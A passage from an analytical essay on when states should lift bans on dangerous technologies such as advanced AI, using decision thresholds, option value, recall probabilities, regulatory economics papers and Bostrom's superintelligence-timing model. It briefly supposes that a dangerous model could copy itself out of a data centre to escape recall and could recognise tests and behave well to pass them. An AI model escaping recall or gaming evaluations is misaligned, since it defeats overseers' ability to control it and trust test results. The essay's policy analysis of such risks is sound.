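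But nine in ten is a high success rate for a recall. If detection, decision and enforcement each have a 90% chance of succeeding, all three succeed only 73% of the time, and the threshold drops to 3.5%. The threshold is about 2% at *r* = 0.5, hardly better than with no recall at all, and 34% at *r* = 0.99. Most of the gain comes from making a good recall mechanism very good, so practice shutdowns may be more valuable than they seem.

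The state should estimate *r* for the case in which the technology is dangerous, since it won't need a recall otherwise. Dangerous technology may also be harder to recall. A model that can break into computers might use that skill to copy itself out of a data centre, and criminals have a reason to save a model that is useful for attacks. A recall that works perfectly on harmless models in exercises could therefore still fail on a dangerous one. For published weights, *r* is close to zero anyway, and the threshold stays near 1%.

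### What waiting is worth

The state can also keep the ban for now and study the technology further. Suppose one more period of study would reveal the truth, and the delay would leave a fraction *d* of the benefit. After the study, the state lifts the ban only if the technology is safe, so waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*dB* on average. Lifting at once is better only if

> *p* / (1 − *p*) < (1 − *d*)*B* / *H*

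If the delay loses 5% of the benefit, *d* is 0.95, and without recall the state should lift the ban now only if the probability of danger is below about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That is twenty times stricter than the first rule. With recall, the limit is about 0.5%.

The reason is easiest to see at a single value of *p*. If the probability of danger is 5%, the choices compare like this:

| Choice | Average result |
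| --- | --- |
| Keep the ban for good | 0 |
| Lift now, without recall | −4.0 |
| Lift now, with recall | +0.41 |
| Study for one period, then decide | +0.90 |

Lifting the ban now with recall is better than keeping it for good, but studying first is better still. The ban itself produces nothing in this example, so all of the 0.90 comes from the state still being able to lift it once it knows the answer. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*.

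Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People can't restore a wilderness after developing it, but they can wait to develop it and may learn in the meantime how much they value it. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more should develop less readily than one who ignores the chance of learning, even if the planner isn't averse to risk. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

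Three conditions have to hold together: the decision is uncertain, it is hard to reverse, and the delay will teach something. Officials who defend a ban often mention the first two and forget the third. Suppose the study catches only a fraction *c* of dangerous technologies and wrongly passes the rest. The limit for lifting at once is then

> *p* / (1 − *p*) < (1 − *d*)*B* / (*cH*)

If a study detects half of all dangers, the limit rises from 0.05% to 0.1%, so waiting is still usually right. If it detects only 5%, the limit rises to the original threshold of 1%, where the study prevents just enough harm to offset the benefit it delays. A ban without a serious research programme has no option value of this kind, however grave the danger.

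The value of *d* is also open to dispute. A company may lose little from a year's delay, while a patient who dies during that year loses everything the technology could have offered. Such losses are central to Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence.

The example also treats lifting as all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need changing when a planner can choose any level of development between none and all. The same is probably true of bans, because a small licensed step can have a much lower *H* than full repeal.

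### When undoing a permission has a price

Under the simple rule, the state makes one decision before lifting the ban and gets one attempt at recall afterwards, but a real regulator keeps learning throughout. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that gathers evidence on whether a product is good or bad. The evidence comes from costly tests before approval and from use afterwards. Evidence from use has no direct cost, but a bad product does harm while that evidence accumulates.

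They find that the best policy sets three thresholds for the regulator's confidence that a product is good. The regulator approves a product if confidence rises above the highest threshold, and stops testing and rejects it if confidence falls below the lowest. It withdraws a product already on sale if confidence falls below the middle threshold. The regulator should therefore demand more confidence to approve a product than to leave it on the market. If confidence is between the middle and highest thresholds, a product already on sale stays on sale, and one still being tested stays in testing.

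That result assumes that withdrawal is free and ends the harm completely, roughly as it did for Makena. In an appendix to an early version of the paper, Henry and colleagues add a fixed cost of withdrawal. As the cost rises:

- the regulator demands more evidence before approving;
- it gives up sooner on products that test badly, because a chance of approval is worth less;
- it tolerates more bad news before withdrawing a product it has approved.

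Once withdrawal costs as much as all the future harm from leaving a bad product on sale, the regulator never withdraws anything. Approval is then final, so the regulator needs as much evidence as it would if the law didn't allow withdrawal.

A state that would lose a lot by withdrawing permission will be slower to do so, so its real chance of recalling the technology is lower than its legal powers suggest. It should allow for this reluctance when it estimates *r*.

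Henry and colleagues also find a reason to demand less evidence. Firms usually pay for the tests, and a firm may gain much less from a good product than society does. If the regulator sets a very high standard, the firm may abandon the tests before they have shown anything. They conclude that when the wider benefits are large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the regulator should approve on somewhat less evidence than it would ideally want. The advice is sound within the model, but the model leaves out the option of the state paying for the tests itself. For a technology that can't be recalled, that seems much safer than approving on less evidence.

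Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, start from a case in which most of the learning happens after approval. A regulator allows or blocks an activity. If it allows the activity, everyone learns the true effect after one period, and the regulator can then have it undone at a cost *k*. Undoing always works in this model, but *k* may be high. The regulator should block the activity at the start only if it expects harm on average *and* *k* is above a certain level. If *k* is low enough, allowing an activity that looks harmful on average can be the right decision.

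This can happen with the earlier numbers. Suppose the benefit of 1 and the harm of 99 are spread evenly over ten years, and the first year reveals whether the technology is dangerous. With a 5% probability of danger, the first year brings an average loss of 0.4. But a safe technology keeps delivering its benefit for nine more years, while a dangerous one does only a tenth of its harm before the state undoes the permission. Over the ten years, the permission is worthwhile if undoing it brings a loss of less than 9.1, or about nine times the whole benefit of a safe technology.

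This reverses the advice from Arrow and Fisher, who assumed that information arrives while the planner waits. Ottaviani and Wickelgren explain that the advice changes when information arrives only if somebody carries out the activity. A regulator has to work out which assumption fits its own case before it applies either conclusion.

If the harm from an activity turns out to be real but smaller than the cost of reversing the approval, the regulator will let the activity continue, even though it should have blocked it at the start. Firms can take advantage of this by making approvals harder to reverse. When the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it thought technical integration of the two services would be difficult. Significant integration followed, which would make a later break-up more costly. The Commission fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information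 about how hard it would be to match the two sets of users.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm free to choose *k* will choose a higher value than is good for society. An AI company could likewise set *k* too high by building its model into hospital software as fast as possible.

The threat that a regulator will later withdraw its approval can also deter firms from useful projects. One remedy in the paper is to compensate the firm if that happens. Compensation might also make recalls easier, since a company that expects payment has less reason to spend four years fighting a recall order.

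### Slow adoption and limited trials

A state can permit some uses of a technology before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, each sector already using it has some chance of being unable to switch back. Some sectors may therefore return to the old technology while others can't and continue to suffer the damage.

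The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting in the sectors where it could do least damage. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and more sectors can join. In their main example:

- The initial probability that a disaster will ever come is 20%. They doubled a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser misuses.
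- If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
- Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.
- Damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output.

Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. By then, the initial 20% probability has fallen, by Bayes' rule, to roughly 3% in the first case and a little over 1% in the second.

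In the model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do is large, for two reasons. Damage in the model is proportional to the technology's power, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. And most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth means adoption should be faster.

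Under these assumptions, the absence of disaster builds up evidence of safety slowly. After *t* years without a disaster, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is *e* to the power 0.05*t*. The state needs a ratio of 25 without recall, which takes 64 years to reach, and a ratio of 2.7 with recall, which takes 20. To decide sooner, the state has to run tests that would expose a danger faster than ordinary life does.

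The weakest assumption here is that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and say that early adoption might instead increase the risk or help people learn. If a danger appears only when the technology is used, years without a disaster under a strict ban are very weak evidence that it is safe.

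*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who gathers evidence through a trial. In the first period, the regulator either allows full release of an AI system or limits it to a certain number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm. In the second period, the regulator approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The best trial size depends on how the expected value of the information compares with the expected harm of adding another user. The paper gives Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as an example of such a trial.

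The model assumes that the regulator can fully reverse the first release. If it can't, the best policy is to permit the system only when its expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm, which is the same rule as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*). This is much less strict than the rule with waiting, because in this model the regulator can't learn about a system without releasing it.

Only the trial has to be reversible. The model ends after the second period, so the final release could be permanent. A developer could run the trial through hosted access and publish the weights only if the results were good enough. The regulator could use the easier 8.5% threshold to approve the trial, but should judge the results by the 1% threshold before allowing publication, which can't be undone.

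Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why the regulator should limit the number of users directly instead of relying on fines or taxes. A limit works whatever developers believe about a system's safety, and they assume that developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who believes that a system is harmless expects to pay no damages, so the threat of damages won't restrain that developer. A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

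In one model, harm grows with the square of how far a system departs from what people want, so uncertainty about the departure adds to the expected harm. A trial may therefore find a small average problem and still leave so much uncertainty that withdrawal is the right choice. Officials should consider how bad the worst remaining possibilities are, as well as what the trial found on average.

The law has to specify what happens when a study is inconclusive. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus examine a regulator that can investigate a product only after it goes on sale. They find that the regulator should have the power to ban without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large, but not when it is small or moderate. The threshold rule gives much the same answer. An inconclusive study barely changes *p*, so the decision depends on whether *p* was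 already too high.

In their model, when the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, a firm gains nothing from investigating its own product because finding harm mostly brings fines. This is a reason not to rely on firms to look for problems voluntarily. A state that wants evidence before it lifts a ban should probably require specific tests and have someone other than the applicant run them.

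### When any one of several states can lift the ban

All of this assumes a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that ten states each ban their companies from publishing a dangerous model's weights, and each can lift its own ban. Each state assesses the evidence independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Once the weights are public, the other states' bans make little difference.

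The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It can happen even when everyone wants the same outcome and judges the evidence carefully, because the most optimistic member of the group decides for all of them, and that member's estimate is likely to be too optimistic. To bring the group's chance of error back to 5%, each of the ten states would have to reduce its own to about 0.5%. A state that could act alone should therefore demand stronger evidence than it would if no other state had the same power. It should also treat the other nine states' refusal as evidence that it may be wrong.

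Voting is a more reliable remedy. If at least six of the ten states had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of wrongly lifting the ban would be around three in a million. In practice it would be far higher, because officials in different countries read the same studies and listen to the same companies, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share. Shared mistakes also make the 40% figure too high.

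Requiring unanimity can block safe relaxations. If each of ten states independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe relaxation, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. With only two vetoes, as MIRI's draft agreement initially provides, the chance is about 10%. The risk of blocking a safe relaxation may be acceptable when the relaxation would be permanent, but it is harder to justify for a six-month licence.

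The curse is weaker for relaxations that can be reversed. If one state wrongly licenses hosted access, it can withdraw the model when it notices, so the mistake is less likely to be permanent. An agreement could therefore let each state license hosted use on its own but require a joint decision before anyone publishes weights.

### Where the numbers run out

The formulas require a starting probability but don't supply one, and experts disagree widely about what it should be. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the threat from AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who consider such fears overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Someone who starts at 0.5% is already below the 1% threshold and needs no further evidence, while someone who starts at 90% needs a likelihood ratio of 891, so the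 two could agree on every test result and still disagree about lifting the ban.

The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids the problem by calling for broad scientific consensus instead of a particular probability. But some scientists who agree that a technology is "safe" may mean a risk of 1% and others one in a million, so the organisers would eventually need a number.

Disagreement about the danger weakens the argument for recall less. In the example, a recall that works nine times in ten divides the required likelihood ratio by about nine, whatever someone's initial estimate of the danger. People who can't agree on the danger could therefore still agree to build the recall mechanism first.

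If the danger is human extinction, and *H* includes everyone who might otherwise have lived in the future, *H* could be billions of times larger than *B*. The threshold would then fall below one in a billion, which no realistic test could meet. Under the formula, the ban would be permanent, whatever anyone learned.

Some people would accept that conclusion. But if *H* includes the distant future, *B* should too. A technology that prevented other disasters might also protect a great many future lives, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*. Another response is to limit how good or bad any outcome can count as being. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the case for using a risky AI depends heavily on whether the value people get from more consumption has an upper limit. Their own model measures damage in units of output, so it gives little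 guidance about extinction.

The threshold is still useful for smaller dangers. For a drug, or an AI model that helps with ordinary cybercrime, officials can roughly estimate the harm and see whether doubling or halving the estimate changes the decision. If it doesn't, they don't need an exact figure.

The most practical limit is the quality of the tests. Hong and colleagues estimated in a laboratory trial that AI multiplied novices' chance of success by about 1.4. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles that chance and safe if it has no effect. A result of 1.4 is about halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, so it is about equally probable in either case. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it barely changes the state's estimate of the danger. The experiment was careful and expensive, but too small to show whether the model was dangerous or safe.

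More testing helps if each test has an independent chance of exposing the danger. If a dangerous model misbehaves in 1% of trials and a safe one never does, about 100 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in favor of the model being safe, and about 320 give a ratio of 25. An automated test could run 320 trials in an afternoon.

But tests of one model are rarely independent. They may all check for the wrong danger, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well every time. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing every test for a reason like this, the likelihood ratio favouring safety can never rise above 10, however many tests the model passes. An initial 20% probability of danger then can't fall below about 2.4%. That is low enough for hosted access with a recall that works nine times in ten, but not for publishing the weights. To justify publication, the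 state would need evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as an understanding of how it works inside.

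## What is lost by keeping the ban

A state that waits for evidence of that kind may keep its ban for decades. It can still lift the ban then, but that won't bring back people the technology could have saved. The ban may also have changed who has the technology and who still understands it. If these losses are large enough, a strict evidence threshold does more harm than good.

### Lives lost during the delay

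About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so each year of delay could mean a great many preventable deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that humanity, like the patient, has no safe option.

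His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, everyone's yearly risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

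> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The ordinary threshold rule gives the same answer, since success adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Before the launch, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5% a year, and after a successful one at a rate *m*₁ of about 0.07%. The risk of the launch starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch is

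> *t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if that number is negative. People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), wherever it started. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
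| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes sense if safety research is very fast, because the work is done soon, or very slow, because people gain little by waiting. Refinements change these numbers but don't change the pattern much. For example, if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the nine-year wait becomes eleven. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

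The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before fully deploying it.

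In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. When it first exists, the chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. Safety work lowers the true risk, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by a fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk. Ignoring the improvement between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second pass lowers it to 12%. Failing the first test would instead raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

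The best policy is then to let test results decide when to launch, with no date fixed in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This favours a ban that ends when certain conditions are met, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, over one that ends on a set date. But real tests may be less informative than those in the model, where a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well on purpose. Bostrom adds that testing helps only to the extent that officials are willing to act on the results.

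### Whose lives the calculation counts

All these results count only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction, leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

If the only goal is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace the people who die. The risk of waiting is then the yearly chance that something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first. An earlier model that Bostrom cites balances the launch risk against this background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk at launch is about 1%, compared with 19% in the table. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, people would wait 38 years instead of nine.

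In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the restriction a "deniability clause" and complains that it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as the mere result of a calculation. He also objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores what they want. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

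Other readers raised similar objections online, and Bostrom answered some of them. He said the restricted view could be one part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately, but he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

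The critic seems right, and a little concern for the future is enough to change the results. Another reader suggested letting people give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that would lengthen the wait from nine years to nearly twenty and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Another objection starts from a footnote, where Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity would then pass the first test if it gave the survivors 1,400 years each, since the average would be 42 years. Few people would accept that trade, so an increase in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

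Critics also pointed out that people might live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that better anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, although he thinks progress has been slow so far. In the paper, he describes a case in which people expect medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, and says that launching superintelligence in 50 years might then make sense. A narrow ban, such as MIRI's draft with its exceptions for medical technology, would still allow this research, so the only lives lost to the ban would be those that nothing short of superintelligence could save.

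The argument from lost lives is more convincing for less extreme technologies. If a state bans a drug that would save some patients and harm others, human survival is not at stake either way. The deaths of patients waiting for the drug are as permanent as the deaths it would have caused.

### Dangers that only use reveals

Waiting for safety research makes sense only if researchers can find the danger while the ban is in force. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a danger that people can discover only by using the technology.

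The model has two periods. In each, full use of an AI system brings a benefit *b*. If the system is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. In the first period, the state chooses how widely people may use the system. Wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show. Full use always reveals it, half use reveals it half the time, and a complete ban never does. In the second period, the state chooses again.

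Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 10, the second period counts 90% as much as the first, and the system has a 15% chance of being harmful. Full use then brings an average loss of 0.5 in the first period, after which the state knows whether the system is harmful. If it is, the state stops using it. Otherwise the state continues and collects the benefit, which is worth about 0.77 on average. Because this gain is larger than the expected first-period loss, allowing the system is the right decision.

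If the state can't stop people from using the system, the second period brings another average loss of 0.45, and allowing full use is clearly a mistake. With the same benefit and damage, the state should act as follows at different probabilities of harm:

| Situation | Allow full use at once | Allow limited use first | Keep the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state learns nothing | Below 10% | Never | Above 10% |
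| It learns from use and can reverse | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% |
| It learns from use and can't reverse | Below 5.5% | 5.5% to about 12% | Above about 12% |

(These limits follow from the payoffs in the model. Some of the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft give different limits, apparently because of slips in the algebra.)

Irreversibility lowers the limit for full use to about a third of what it is when the state can reverse its decision. But between 10% and 12%, a state that would otherwise have kept its ban should still allow some use to learn from it. Gans points out that the prospect of learning makes an optimistic state more cautious and a pessimistic one more willing to experiment.

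He contrasts this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers discover harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this in the model where AI spreads slowly through the economy. Under lab learning, the state learns nothing extra from allowing early use. If it can reverse its decision, the prospect of learning doesn't affect how soon it should allow the technology, but if it can't, that prospect is a reason to wait.

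The right assumption depends on the danger. According to Gans, laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials. They are worse at predicting how people will respond. A chatbot might demotivate pupils by making their work hard to assess, or it might give them a better tutor, and a school trial of a few weeks could easily miss the second effect. Gans is mainly concerned with harms of this kind, along with lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen is much closer to the kind of risk that laboratory tests can assess. Testers can measure it in a locked building, and a state would not want to wait for an attack to learn about it.

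The model's case for early use is also weaker when the possible damage is very large. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 0.1% without learning and 0.19% with learning and full reversal. With only two periods, learning can never quite double this limit. A longer future would raise it further, because a safe technology would bring benefits for many years after the experiment. But the model assumes that full use reveals every harm by the end of the first period, and that the state can then stop without further loss. If a harm took ten years to appear, firms and users would have had ten years to become dependent on the technology before the state tried to stop it.

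Gans suggests two ways a state can prepare for the possibility that a technology turns out to be harmful. It can invest in limiting the damage, for example through better cybersecurity, which also makes it less urgent to discover a harm early. It can also pay researchers to keep several designs in development, so that it can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. This would make a recall easier, because fewer businesses would be left without an alternative to the banned design.

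### Bans that wear away

A ban may also fail before the state has learned enough to lift it safely. If research and chip production continue, more people will be able to acquire a dangerous capability each year, until the ban no longer stops anyone determined to have it. In that case, the state may have to choose between deliberately relaxing the ban, with licences and monitoring, and losing control of the technology later.

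Bostrom writes that under a ban, work may go underground or move to less cooperative states and less scrupulous developers. In the worst case, a pause could last until a dangerous AI model can run on ordinary consumer hardware, after which nobody could govern it. If a ban exempts national security, research could move into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety work. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

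The importance of erosion depends on how likely the ban is to collapse and what the state does with the time before then. Suppose that relaxing the ban now, under supervision, carries a 10% risk of disaster. Two more years of research would lower that risk to 2%, but if the ban collapses first, the risk is 20%. Ignoring the benefits people lose by waiting, the state should wait if the chance of a collapse in those two years is below 44%. A fairly fragile ban can therefore still be worth keeping. But if the research would not lower the risk, any chance of a collapse is a reason to relax the ban now.

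A related argument is that stored-up progress makes the eventual release more dangerous. It goes like this:

1. A ban stops companies from training more capable models, but engineers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. When the ban ends, companies can use all these improvements at once.
3. Their first new models are far more capable than the last ones before the ban. Without a ban, several generations would have come in between.
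4. Testers and governments never get to practise on those intermediate models, so they meet the most dangerous ones unprepared.

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's drafters assume, a data centre that sat idle for five years could then train as if it had 243 times its original computing power, without any new chips.

The argument is strongest when a ban ends suddenly. A state that still controls the chips can release the stored-up progress gradually. In this example, it could first cut its old training limit by a factor of 243, which would allow only models about as capable as those before the ban. It could then triple the limit every six months and test the new models after each step. The release would take two and a half years, or somewhat longer if the state had to compensate for further progress. It can't do this if the ban has collapsed, or if a newly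 elected government repeals it in one day.

How much progress builds up during a ban also depends on what the ban covers. Chips and methods accumulate if it stops only large training runs. MIRI's draft would also restrict some research and count chips, so less would build up. But such a ban intrudes on far more people, and Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction, which would also be hard to undo.

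Relaxing a ban because it is eroding will probably speed up the erosion, since relaxation brings in more money, more researchers, and more chips for unmonitored groups to buy. Erosion is therefore a much stronger argument for relaxations that keep the technology under supervision than for full repeal.

### Bans that nobody lifts

The opposite danger is that a temporary ban becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Officials may find good reasons at every review to wait a little longer.

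Bostrom gives two explanations of how this could happen. One is that people give far more weight to immediate drawbacks than to distant ones. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute, and officials might postpone a launch date in the same way. The other explanation does not require anyone to be inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades suits them. When those decades have passed, a new group with the same reasons for delay will have replaced them.

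He thinks competition would normally prevent this. If one company pauses because it is ahead, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grew out of a political movement that made it shameful to support the technology. A well-enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. MIRI's draft carries this risk because either the United States or China could veto a higher training limit forever.

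Halts on American pathogen research offer some evidence of how bans can last longer than planned. Officials took more than three times as long as planned to replace the general halts of 2014 and 2025 with rules for deciding which experiments could go ahead, but both times they eventually did so. These halts cost little, were fairly obscure and applied in only one country, so they may be a poor guide to a global ban on superintelligence.

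An expiry date can stop a ban from continuing by default, but it can be dangerous if the technology becomes legal whenever officials fail to agree. Where the effects can't be recalled, one missed deadline could do permanent damage. A safer rule would legalise only the recallable steps on the expiry date. For example, without an extension, a small hosted trial could become legal, while publishing weights would still need a positive decision. The law could also require officials to say at each review what evidence would change their minds and who was collecting it, since officials who can't answer are in effect defending a permanent ban.

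### Skills that the ban erodes

A long ban can also leave a state without people who can judge whether lifting it is safe. Much of the relevant skill is tacit and fades without practice. At the US nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, the designers who best understood how to build a weapon were also the best at recognizing when to distrust a computer's prediction about it.

The same could happen in AI. Safety researchers learn by examining capable models, and a ban on training such models leaves them with older ones. This is partly why critics of MIRI's draft say it would slow the research needed to end the ban. After twenty years, officials deciding whether to lift the ban might have no advisers who had ever worked on a leading model. The people still able to build one might be in countries that had ignored the ban.

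A state can prevent some of this by exempting research that preserves the skill, as Yoshihiro Kawaoka's work without live virus did during the American pause on risky pathogen research. An AI ban could similarly let a few monitored laboratories train and study models below the danger level.

The loss of skill that makes a ban hard to lift safely also makes it easier to enforce, because skill helps people break a ban. A state that wants to lift its ban someday has to keep some experts in practice and accept the risk that they will leave or share what they know. It could limit that risk by concentrating them in a few places where inspectors know them by name.

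### When irreversibility favours caution

Economists have studied for decades whether the chance to learn more later is a reason to hold back now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares two people who face the same choice and are equally uncertain today, but expect to learn different amounts before they choose again.

When one option is final and the other leaves the choice open, better information is useful only to someone who takes the second, because only they can still act on it. So if a person who expects to learn little would keep the choice open, a person who expects to learn more would too.

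Epstein then considers a planner who can turn farmland into highways now or later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Suppose an acre will later be worth either 4 more or 4 less as farmland than as road, with equal probability. If the planner won't know which by then, keeping the acre as farmland for now adds nothing on average, because the possible gain and loss cancel out. If the planner will know, they can keep the farmland in the first case and pave it in the second, which adds 2 on average. The planner should therefore pave less now if they expect to learn more.

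The rule does not hold in other cases. Spending savings is also irreversible, but Epstein finds that someone who expects to learn more about the future does not necessarily spend less today. Early news makes flexibility more useful, but it also gives people time to adjust, so they may need a smaller reserve. He gets a similarly mixed result for a firm.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product that may do damage later, such as a possibly toxic substance. They find that the prospect of scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *risk aversion*. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. In the standard family of utility functions, which describes risk aversion with a single number, the condition holds only if that number is below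 1. Economists often use higher values for income, so the condition may not hold.

For this reason, Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the familiar advice to keep more flexibility when more is uncertain has a weak economic basis. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the advice holds more widely than economists generally recognise, including whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

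A ban on publishing dangerous weights is closer to the highway example than to the savings account example, because publication can't be reversed and anything learned afterwards is of little help in getting the weights back. The economic doubts matter more for decisions about how much to allow, such as how many chips to export each year, where a state can partly make up for a mistake by exporting fewer later.

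In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) warns that calling a loss irreversible can't settle a dispute by itself, because time runs in one direction and every loss is in some sense permanent. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will ever have that oil in those five years. In this sense, a ban and its repeal are both irreversible.

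He distinguishes two more useful meanings. The first is a loss of options, which justifies giving something up to keep a choice open. An investor may buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today, because the cost might fall. A state with a ban similarly gives up benefits now to keep the option of deciding later. That option is worth less if the state is unlikely ever to use it, or if the ban may collapse first.

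In the second meaning, a loss is irreversible because nothing can replace what is gone, as when a species dies out. Sunstein says that this meaning does not favor any particular policy. Keeping a ban can cause an irreplaceable loss if a patient dies waiting for a treatment, and so can lifting it if someone dies because a state permitted the technology too soon.

The two meanings of irreversibility can support opposite decisions. Suppose a hosted medical model could save patients this year, and its developer could switch it off within hours. Keeping the ban would preserve hardly any options, because the state could lift it and quickly reimpose it, while the deaths of patients the model could have saved would be permanent. Irreversibility is then a reason to lift the ban. If the developer instead wanted to publish the weights, allowing it would remove nearly all the state's options and give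 patients little that hosted access could not.

People can also exploit uncertainty. Gollier and Treich (2008), in *Precautionary principle*, note that interest groups may use a lack of scientific evidence to promote themselves, and that governments may use precaution as a cover for protectionism. A company that already sells a licensed model benefits if its competitors' models are banned, while a company that wants to publish a model benefits from exaggerating the harm caused by delay. Officials should therefore ask both companies for evidence that others can check.
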